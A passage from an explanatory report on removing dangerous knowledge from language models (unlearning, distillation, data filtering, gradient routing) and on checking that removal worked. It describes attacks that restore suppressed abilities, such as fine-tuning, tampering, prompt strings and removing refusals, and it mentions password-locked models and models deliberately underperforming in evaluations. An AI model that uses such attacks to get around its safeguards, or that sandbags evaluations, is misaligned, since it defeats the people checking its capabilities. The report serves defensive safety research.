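where L_forget is the error on dangerous text. Gradient ascent with a retain term has almost the same loss, but measures the error before any attack, at θ. The change is expensive, because every update now needs a small fine-tuning run of its own. It also prepares the model only for attacks that resemble the simulated ones.

O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance*, cite two later studies in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They left it out of their own experiments as too resource-intensive and delicate. Instead they tried latent adversarial training, a similar method in which the simulated attacker disturbs the model's internal activity rather than changing its weights. They combined this with circuit breaking, which trains the model until its activity on dangerous text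 points in a direction unrelated to the original one. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training.

Xiao and colleagues found that retraining works so quickly because it reverses changes along the dominant components of a model's activity much faster than changes along the minor ones. Their 2026 defence, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore subtracts the dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss. Suppose a layer's activity on a sentence about a virus is 10 along a dominant component and 0.5 along a minor one. Ordinary unlearning can make progress by changing the 10, but with MCU, training has to change the 0.5.

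Adding MCU to RMU alone did little, and the strong results come from combining it with two other methods. MLP Breaking pushes the output of certain blocks in each layer away from its original direction. Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), which Sondej and Yang developed, removes dominant components from the weight updates. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on held-out cyber facts, with recovery fractions calculated from the scores. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6 on those facts and 65.1 on MMLU.

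| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Recovery fraction | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 94% | 61.8 |
| with MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 82% | 60.4 |
| with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 45% | 65.0 |
| with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 18% | 64.7 |

Most of the gain comes from CIR, and MCU adds a smaller one. The recovery fractions exaggerate MCU's share because the model with CIR alone started below the 25% expected from guessing, and so had more room to rise. The scores after retraining, 37.2 and 31.6, are a fairer comparison. On dangerous biology, the full combination scored 26.4 after retraining, close to guessing and down from an original 64.0. This is far better than any RMU result in the same test, and the combination lowered the model's MMLU score by less than one point.

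There are reasons to wait before relying on this method. Xiao and colleagues concentrated on retraining and left rounding and jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) to later work. Under their formula, retraining still reverses changes along minor components, but slowly, although they also argue that an attacker's updates along those components tend to cancel out. The results also depend on the method's details. Part of what it subtracts is the average activity over the forget set. When they left that average in, the biology score after retraining rose to 35.4, worse than the 29.7 they got with no MCU at all. The largest model they tried had 9 billion parameters. After TAR, it would also be useful to see how the method holds up against attackers with no stake in it.

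### Moving the behaviour into new weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether unlearning would last if it worked perfectly. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages, until their outputs hardly differed and the bilingual model appeared no better at Korean than the oracle. But when they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it.

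They also trained a third model to copy the oracle, this time starting from random weights. It behaved like the other two and relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

This is good evidence that outputs alone can't show whether an ability is gone, and it explains why distillation helps. The bilingual model already had Korean vocabulary and grammar in its weights, and to copy the oracle it only had to stop using them. The model with random weights started with no Korean and could learn only what the oracle's outputs contained. It was trained on Korean text, but to match the oracle's poor predictions of the next fragment rather than the fragment that actually followed.

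A developer with a dangerous model has no oracle to distill from, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers. They made these with gradient ascent plus a retain term, RMU, or MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every possible token (fragment of text) the same probability on forget-set text. They distilled each teacher into a fresh network of the same size. They then attacked the students with up to 500 steps of fine-tuning on Korean, about 8 million tokens, at ten learning rates, and counted the most successful attack. The students relearned Korean far more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to a model that had never seen it.

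They repeated the experiment with arithmetic, making a 300-million-parameter model forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The multiplication problems used only numbers up to 20, so a model could memorise the 400 products as separate facts instead of learning multiplication as a skill. The arithmetic experiment may therefore be no better a guide than the earlier one to removing a skill such as writing exploits.

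The arithmetic test also showed that a student inherits its teacher's faults. The original model got about 87% of problems right, both on addition and subtraction and on the operations to be forgotten. After MaxEnt, it got 80% right on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on the forgotten operations, compared with 62% and 6.8% after RMU. RMU's student was less resistant to retraining than MaxEnt's student, presumably because its teacher's answers still showed more of the forbidden skill.

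The drawback is the cost, because training a student from random weights is close to training a new model. Lee and colleagues offer a cheaper version, which they call UNDO, in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · β · N

N is random noise, α sets how much of the teacher to destroy, and β scales the noise. The student starts as a copy of the teacher when α = 0 and as a random network when α = β = 1. For example, if a weight is 0.5, α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and the noise value is 0.2, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.21. At these settings the damage mostly shrinks the weights. Distillation then repairs the student until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the training data once. More damage makes the student harder to retrain but takes longer to repair.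 At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted retraining as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels on only 0.01% of the training data, while filtering requires labels on all of it.

In the Korean and arithmetic tests, UNDO also withstood retraining better than two methods designed to resist it, sharpness-aware minimisation and representation noising. The first looks for weights that can be changed slightly with little effect on the model's outputs, and the second scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget set.

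UNDO's advantage was smaller on dangerous knowledge. With Gemma 2 2B, a Google model of 2 billion parameters, UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP biology and cyber facts across seven kinds of attack. But the model's MMLU score fell by nearly 5%, and other methods reached a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues think they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used to train the model. A developer with the original data and enough computing power could test that explanation. So far, UNDO has clearly outperformed other methods only on small models with artificial tasks.

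Distillation could also let a developer shrink a model and remove its dangerous capabilities at the same time. Companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to serve, so a company that unlearned the dangerous ability first would get a smaller model without it for little extra money. All the students in these experiments were as large as their teachers, so this combination is still a proposal. There is no obvious reason why a smaller student would pick up more of the ability that unlearning suppressed in its teacher, though it would also lose some general ability. The results also give some support to the idea that Kimi K3 is weak at exploits because it was distilled from filtered answers.

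### Leaving the material out

A model that never read the dangerous material has nothing to recover. Data filtering aims to remove this material before training, but it is hard to find among hundreds of millions of documents. O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 papers on the biology that WMDP covers. Any document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training set, which cleared about 92% of the original training text with very little computation. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

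The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on unfiltered text and some on filtered text. The strictest filter didn't use the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, between 8% and 9% of the total. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did much worse on WMDP biology questions, and no better than chance when the researchers hid the answer options and compared the probability of each answer separately. The ordinary format can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest option scores 46%.

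The researchers then attacked the models with about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the papers the filter was meant to remove. The filtered models still resisted, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text, which had quickly undone circuit breaking, had no effect on a filtered model's biology knowledge. The one attack that worked surprisingly well disturbed the models' internal activity directly. It worked only when the answer options were visible, so it may have taught the models to guess better.

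This is still not much protection in absolute terms. The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia chips and used less than 0.06% as much text as the models had trained on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to fine-tune for 100 steps could almost certainly continue for thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be a shortage of good data, and cite the cost of assembling WMDP. That argument is reasonable for truly dangerous material, which nobody publishes as a tidy collection. It is weaker for the subjects they tested, because researchers can register to get a collection of text on them.

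The argument is weaker still for biological models. EvolutionaryScale left viral proteins out of the training data for the open version of ESM3, and the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, filtered their training data too. Restoring the missing knowledge to such a model takes genetic sequences rather than expert explanations, and public databases already hold the sequences of many viruses. Evidence that a filtered language model resists retraining is therefore poor evidence that a filtered biological model would.

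An attacker can also get around filtering without retraining the model, by supplying the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because they could still use facts they had not learnt in training. Circuit breaking prevented this, and adding it to a filtered model also made the model more resistant to attacks that put worked examples in the prompt. But every combination of defences failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

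This gap matters little if a web search finds the abstract, because the attacker could have read it without the model. For a closed model the gap can even be useful, since the developer could connect a filtered model to a library of restricted papers for approved virologists and to nothing for everyone else.

The researchers also tried teaching the filtered models falsehoods in place of the missing facts, by adding biology papers that Claude had rewritten to be wrong. This didn't help, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the models' scores, perhaps because any text that sounds like biology helps a model guess at biology questions.

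Filtering also seems to suit some abilities better than others. Other groups filtered toxic language out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn or infer from almost any text. Exploit writing doesn't fit neatly into either category because so much of it is ordinary programming, so it is hard to predict how much a developer such as Moonshot would gain by filtering cyber material.

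### Giving the knowledge its own weights

Every filter makes mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A looser filter would discard less useful science but let more dangerous documents through.

An alternative, gradient routing, trains the model on all the data but limits which weights each document can change. Each training step computes a gradient, which gives the size and direction of the change to each weight, and gradient routing blocks the part that would change weights the developer hasn't chosen for that document. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* and used it to remove abilities. They added extra neurons to a model, directed the learning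 from forget-set text into them, and deleted them after training. A short round of fine-tuning on harmless text then repaired the damage. They first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model that wrote children's stories, with forests and trees as the forbidden subject, and later on a 700-million-parameter model.

Cloud and colleagues argue that routing has an advantage over filtering out labelled dangerous documents, because it also catches documents nobody labelled. They call this effect absorption. In one experiment, they steered only the word "California" into a single position in the model's internal activity. Afterwards, that position also responded to Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not steered anywhere.

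Shilov and colleagues refined the method and measured absorption directly. They reserve a small part of every layer for the forbidden subject and treat each document according to its label:

| Label | What the model uses | Which weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | All weights | Only the reserved ones |
| Harmless | All but the reserved ones | All but the reserved ones |
| Uncertain | All weights | All weights |

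The training in the middle row teaches the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights. At the end, the developer sets those weights to zero.

To test how much leaked past the labels, the researchers trained a model of 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forbidden subject, and left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled. From those 144 million unlabelled tokens, the final model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, a leak of 0.7%. With filtering, the model learns in full from whatever the filter misses. The leak seems to be small because, once the reserved weights have learned some Spanish, the model relies on them for any Spanish text, and training then adjusts them the most. The leak also shrank as the models grew from 8 million parameters to 64 million. If that trend continued, routing would work better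 in larger models, but 64 million parameters is far from a trillion, so it may not.

They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They measured how much biology text it took to bring the model's error back down to that of a model trained on everything.

| Model | Biology text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 |
| Biology articles filtered out | 85 |
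| Medicine, chemistry and environment filtered out too | 92 |
| Reserved weights deleted | 92 |

The original training set held roughly 137 million tokens of biology, and the attacker had to supply about two thirds of that amount. This is close to the effort needed to teach the subject to a model that never knew it. Undoing RMU took far less. After the deletion, the model also knew more chemistry and medicine than the strictly filtered one, which was trained without any articles on those subjects.

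Routing made training 5–6% less efficient, and the final model was slightly worse on general text, which may partly explain why it relearned slowly. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model that was equally weak in general, the two ended up relearning at about the same pace. Their models were too small to answer WMDP questions, so all of these results measure how well a model predicts text about biology and don't directly measure what someone could do with the model. The researchers expect a routed model to use facts from the prompt just as a filtered one does.

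Shankar and colleagues have a more basic objection to methods that edit particular parts of a trained model. They argue that knowledge in a large model is spread out and tangled, and can be isolated only approximately. Routing partly avoids this problem because developers choose where the knowledge will go before the model learns it. Cloud and colleagues make the same point about pruning, where a researcher has to find the right weights after training and the model often relearns quickly. But routing can separate only knowledge that the labels distinguish. If attackers and defenders need the same fact, it has to go either in the part of the model that can be removed or in the part that is kept.

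A single training run gives the developer both the complete model and the reduced one, so it doesn't have to choose one version for everyone. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends this by giving each of several restricted subjects its own small module in every layer, so that one trained network can stand in for five models trained on separately filtered data. This would make the two-version arrangement that Li and colleagues recommended much cheaper to run, and a virologist could get the biology module without the cyber one. The method suits closed models best, because a company that publishes weights has to delete the modules first or its users will have them too.

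Researchers have also begun to use routing after the original training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) keeps a finished model's weights fixed and steers what the model learns in further training into removable adapters. It tests models of up to 32 billion parameters, while earlier routing experiments used at most 5 billion. The method could stop a model from keeping a bad habit it picks up in fine-tuning, but it can't remove what the model learnt earlier, because that knowledge is in the fixed weights.

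### What is still possible after release

The table compares the approaches using the best evidence for each. The resistance figures come from different models and attacks, so they show roughly how strong each defence is but can't be used to rank the last three.

| | Resistant unlearning | Unlearning, then distillation | Data filtering | Deletable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer must act | After training | After training | Before training | Before training, then delete at any time |
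| Cost | A round of fine-tuning; much more for TAR | 60–80% of retraining in small tests | Under 1% of training, plus labelling | 5–6% of training, plus some labelling |
| Resistance to retraining | 9–18% of lost WMDP accuracy returned (Xiao and colleagues) | Close to a filtered model over 500 steps (Lee and colleagues) | Held for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (O'Brien and colleagues) | As good as strict filtering; seven times RMU (Shilov and colleagues) |
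| Harm to other abilities | Under 1 point on MMLU in those tests | Nearly 5% on MMLU | None found outside biology | Slightly worse on general text |
| Largest model tested | 9 billion parameters | 2 billion | 6.9 billion | 254 million for retraining; 32 billion for habits learnt in fine-tuning |

A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in a model it already serves can no longer filter that model's training data. It can filter the data for its next model, but it would have to pay for a whole training run, and customers need a model to use in the meantime. Deleting reserved weights would be the fastest remedy, because it requires no training except perhaps a brief repair, but only a developer that reserved them from the start can do it.

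Otherwise the developer has to start with the trained model. Resistant unlearning is quick enough to use in an emergency, and it may well be enough for a closed model with no fine-tuning service. Distillation takes longer and costs far more, but it produces a replacement whose weights never held the ability, provided the teacher has really stopped showing it. Neither method helps with copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so filtering and deletion before release are much more valuable to a company that publishes its weights than to one that keeps them private.

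## How do evaluators check that a capability is gone?

A lower benchmark score doesn't by itself show that a model has lost a capability. For example, a model fine-tuned to stop writing browser exploits may still be able to write them but refuse, may be failing at the answer format, or may regain its old performance after a few minutes of retraining. The table lists the steps of a fuller check and the mistake each one guards against.

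| Step | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Testing a claim so vague that no result could refute it |
| 2. Give the unadjusted model the same tests | Crediting the adjustment with a weakness the model already had |
| 3. Test knowledge, then whole tasks | Taking lost facts for a lost skill |
| 4. Test a version trained not to refuse | Taking refusal for inability |
| 5. Apply strong elicitation | Missing an ability because the prompts were poor |
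| 6. Retrain the model and test again | Taking suppression for erasure |
| 7. Test the model's other abilities | Taking general damage for selective removal |
| 8. Have outsiders repeat the work | Relying on a developer that wants its model to pass |

### The claim and the comparison

To test the claim that a model "cannot write exploits", evaluators must first specify which exploits, with which tools and after how much effort. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt makes it do so, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. When the task is translating single French words, asking the model to imitate a professional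 translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not.

This definition covers only what prompts can bring out, so a claim that an open-weight model has lost a capability also has to cover retraining. A testable claim might be that the adjusted model can exploit fewer than 5% of known browser flaws when given the source code, a debugger and ten attempts, even after someone spends $20,000 retraining it on public exploit code. The developer of a closed model with no fine-tuning service could reasonably leave out the retraining condition.

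Shankar and colleagues divide removal claims into three levels. In behavioural suppression, the model stops giving answers that reveal the knowledge. In representation-level attenuation, its internal activity also carries less of that knowledge. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one that never trained on the material. They conclude that current benchmarks measure suppression well but can't certify that removal will hold up when someone tries to recover the knowledge.

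To check any claim that a capability is gone, evaluators have to give the original and modified models the same tests, with the same tools and number of attempts. This is harder when the developer limited the capability before training, because there may be no unmodified version to test. OpenAI had this problem with gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, because it had filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) instead compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of about the same general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the cut seems to have had little effect. But other differences between the models may hide a real effect, and a version of gpt-oss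 trained on the full data would have been a much better comparison.

### Why a low multiple-choice score proves little

WMDP, the benchmark used for most of the unlearning results, gives four options per question, so a model that guesses scores 25% on average. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 30% would then mean it knows about 7% of the answers, or roughly 85 of the 1,273 biology questions. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign of missing knowledge. That is reasonable for an unaltered model, but unlearning can lower the score without removing the knowledge.

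A model can, for instance, fail to give a letter. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored only 14% on the biology questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it gave a valid answer to just 37% of them. Those valid answers were right 39% of the time. On the other questions, the letter it ranked highest was right about 25% of the time, no better than guessing. The overall score therefore reflects both some surviving knowledge and many invalid answers. The 39% is not a fair estimate of the model's overall knowledge either, since the model may be more likely to give a valid answer when it recognises the subject.

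Evaluators can avoid invalid answers by comparing the probabilities of the four letters, or by instructing the model to output only a letter. But this can hide a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares the usual format with open-ended versions of the WMDP questions and finds that models refuse less when they have to answer with a letter. A model may therefore pick the right letter but refuse to explain the same fact to a user who asks directly.

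Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that the scoring method can change whether unlearning appears to have worked. They added the kind of automatically found prompt string that Łucki and colleagues had used to recover hidden knowledge. An unlearned model then scored 53.9% on the biology questions when they checked which of the four answer letters it preferred, but 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. In another test, they searched for short strings that would make Zephyr-7B give the correct answer. When the model only had to prefer the right letter, unlearning with RMU or NPO made the search slightly less successful. When it had to write the answer, RMU lowered the success rate on biology and cyber, while NPO tended to raise it above that of the original model.

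Some WMDP answers are also guessable. O'Brien and colleagues had found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on biology. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a small set of cyber questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions where an attempt to restore the unlearned knowledge raised accuracy, but in only one of the other seven. One of the questions on which unlearning was easiest to undo is about what the "-max_len" setting does in a software-testing tool. A model could work out from the name that it sets the maximum length of a test input.

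A score that stays high can be misleading too. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether the correct answers shared any long keyword with the texts that researchers use as the forget set. In biology 92.9% did, but in cyber only 46.1% did, and many of the matches were accidental. A model could therefore lose everything in the forget set and still answer many of the cyber questions. Its high score would reflect gaps in the forget set more than a failure of the unlearning method, but the developer's model would still have the knowledge.

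*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly used multiple-choice questions to judge whether a capability has been removed. Feng and colleagues recommend testing the same knowledge in several formats and publishing the results for each. For dangerous knowledge, the model's written answers matter most, because an attacker is unlikely to already have a list of possible answers that includes the correct one.

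### Whole tasks, and how many of them

Good answers to knowledge questions don't show that a model can write an exploit, so evaluators also need to give it whole tasks. For a browser exploit, they give the model the code and the tools, have it write the exploit, and check whether its program takes over a test machine. Giving credit for intermediate stages can reveal a difference between two models even when neither finishes.

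Such tasks take a lot of work to build, so evaluators often have only a few dozen, and the results are noisy. Suppose the original model solves a share p₁ of n independent tasks and the adjusted model solves a share p₂. If the two sets of results are unrelated, the 95% margin on the difference is approximately

margin = 1.96 · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

A range built with this margin should contain the true difference in about 95 of 100 such evaluations. The table applies the formula to a fall from 60% to 50%.

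| Tasks | Measured fall | 95% margin | Range for the true fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | about 14 points | −4 to 24 points |
| 400 | 10 points | about 7 points | 3 to 17 points |

With 100 tasks, the result is compatible with a large loss of ability, no loss, or even a small gain. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks are much less informative than 100 separate tasks. Flaws from the same program aren't fully independent either.

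Giving both models the same tasks can narrow the margin, because some tasks are easy for both models and others are hard for both. Suppose that on 100 shared tasks the adjusted model fails 14 that the original solved and solves 4 that the original failed. The fall is still 10 points, but the margin now depends on those two counts, b = 14 and c = 4:

margin = 1.96 · √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

This gives a margin of about 8 points, so the true fall is probably between 2 and 18. If one model's success on a task were unrelated to the other's, b and c would be about 30 and 20, and the margin would return to 14.

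A model that fails every task in a test may still solve others. If its true success rate is p, the chance of failing n independent tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 browser tasks in the British and American evaluation. If those tasks were a fair sample of browser flaws, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. To support the claim that a model solves fewer than 5% of such tasks, evaluators would have to see it fail about 60 in a row.

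### Is it refusing?

On most tests, a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The released version of gpt-oss scored about zero on long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it always refused to answer. Human experts score about 20% on these questions. After OpenAI trained the model to comply and to perform better at biology, it scored higher than the experts.

Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals with a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Developers of closed models can often skip this step because they already have a version without refusals, like the "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview.

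Training away an unlearned model's refusals, though, can also undo the unlearning. Ten harmless examples were enough to undo most of RMU's effect, so a model that can write exploits only after this step may have regained an ability that it had really stopped showing. Evaluators can avoid this problem by applying the unlearning to a version that never learnt to refuse and comparing the result with an untouched copy. If the unlearned version fails at exploits, refusal training can't be the reason.

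### Hiding an ability to test the testers

When elicitation fails to bring out an ability, evaluators can't normally tell whether the model lacks it or they didn't try hard enough. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues got around this problem by building models whose hidden abilities they already knew. They trained a capable model to answer as well as it could if the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore its full performance without the password, and could grade each elicitation method by how close it brought the model to its score with the password.

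The programming experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek that imitated a 1-billion-parameter one unless it saw the password. Fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as code and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, presumably because a single letter gives much less information about what the trainer wants. Training on one subject also tended to restore performance on others, even when each had its own password.

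The quality of the examples mattered a lot. When Greenblatt and colleagues used solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model became better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below its own hidden level, however many solutions they used. An evaluator whose examples are worse than what the model can secretly do may therefore underestimate its ability. This is a particular problem when the model might write better exploits than its testers can.

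They also tried reinforcement learning, for which an evaluator needs only a way to check answers. This recovered most of the performance on code, but it did badly on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that almost never solved the problems, because there were too few correct answers to reward. This method would suit exploits, since a computer can check whether they work, but only if the model sometimes succeeds or earns credit for partial progress.

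These models are probably easier to unlock than ones whose abilities are hidden for other reasons, because the researchers had just trained them to be good at the tasks and a password is a very simple condition. In a small artificial experiment, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning, though the number was still small. A model might also deliberately underperform during an evaluation, which is another reason to train it on the task and not just prompt it.

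As a control, evaluators of an adjusted model could lock a copy of the original in the same way and apply their elicitation methods to both models. If the methods don't unlock the copy, their failure to elicit the capability from the adjusted model is weak evidence that it is gone.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

A tampering test changes the model's weights or internal activity instead of only prompting it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of this kind in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B Instruct forget dangerous biology and saved eight versions from each training run. They tested these 64 models and one public model with five ways of searching for effective prompts and six kinds of tampering: pruning, two ways of disturbing the internal activity, and three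 kinds of fine-tuning.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology for the best version from each method, before and after the most successful attack of each type. The last column shows the MT-Bench conversation score, out of 10.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
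| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

Circuit breaking looks excellent in the first two columns of scores. An evaluator who tried only the five prompt attacks would have found a gain of just 2 points and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but tampering raised the score by 40 points. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. TAR was the most resistant method, but the model trained with it could barely hold a conversation.

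Che and colleagues also asked what these tests imply for closed models, whose customers can't alter the weights. Evaluators can't try every prompt, because there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. So the researchers borrow a principle from engineers, who design buildings to withstand several times the expected load. Fine-tuning is a harsher test than prompting because it can remove whatever blocks an ability, while a prompt has to get around it. If fine-tuning can't restore an ability, a prompt probably can't either.

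The results mostly support this. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks on biology text did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK's AI Security Institute then tried its own prompt attacks, which it had kept secret from the colleagues who built the defences, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a conservative estimate of what prompting could bring out, though not a guaranteed upper limit. For closed models, the estimate can be far too pessimistic, as the gap between 28 and 66 for circuit breaking suggests. A large gap means that the model still has the knowledge, and its safety depends on nobody finding the right prompt.

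Milder tampering, such as pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text, tended to work best on the same models as prompt attacks did, so it gave some idea of which models were vulnerable to prompts. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the success of the worst prompt attack, including tampering raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. The gain is modest, all the unlearned models came from one 8-billion-parameter original, and the experiment tested knowledge only with multiple-choice questions.

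### Did the test teach the answer?

Retraining can make a model appear to recover knowledge it never had. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU benchmark, on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 couldn't have known anything about these authors beforehand, so it must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written.

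Feng and colleagues similarly argue that a prompt string could, in principle, contain all the answers it seems to bring out. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 100 × log₂ 32,000, or 1,500 bits. Specifying the correct option for 55% of 1,300 questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits. To test the idea, they trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it had memorised the answers, then searched for a string that worked on that model. When they added the string to the questions for the original Llama, which hadn't seen the answers, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

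This shows that a string can raise a score without undoing any unlearning, but it is weaker evidence that strings did so in earlier experiments. Łucki and colleagues used fewer than ten questions to search for their string, so it is unlikely to have contained the answers to over a thousand others. It may have helped the model use clues such as the length of the options, which would fit with the fact that it didn't help when the model had to write its answers out.

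Evaluators can rule out such effects by putting a model that never had the knowledge through the same retraining. Deeb and Roger did this with their invented people and found that teaching could explain little of the recovery they saw. Che and colleagues' original model is also a useful control, because a prompt attack raised its score by 5 points. A rise of that size in an unlearned model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a removed capability has returned.

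### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, it tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, which is a poor measure of what someone could do with a model after retraining it. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They then trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, with OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods.

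For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it specialist questions, including WMDP's. OpenAI also had another of its models, o3, put errors into laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could practise finding them. For cybersecurity, gpt-oss practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which a player breaks into a program or system to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, which it had judged to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which it expects a model to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

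| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the training | Large gains on many tests, partly from removing refusals | Slight gain on professional-level puzzles, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the others | Worse on all tests |
| What it still couldn't do | Match experts at finding errors in protocols | Complete any simulated network attack without hints, which o3 couldn't do either |

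SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests and found that the retrained model performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model already available, even when R1 could search the web. OpenAI concluded that the release would add slightly at most to the biological abilities available to attackers, and this contributed to its decision to publish.

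The cyber training probably achieved little because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks and its mistakes were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. That many attempts would be feasible for an attacker searching public code for flaws, but probably not for one trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network.

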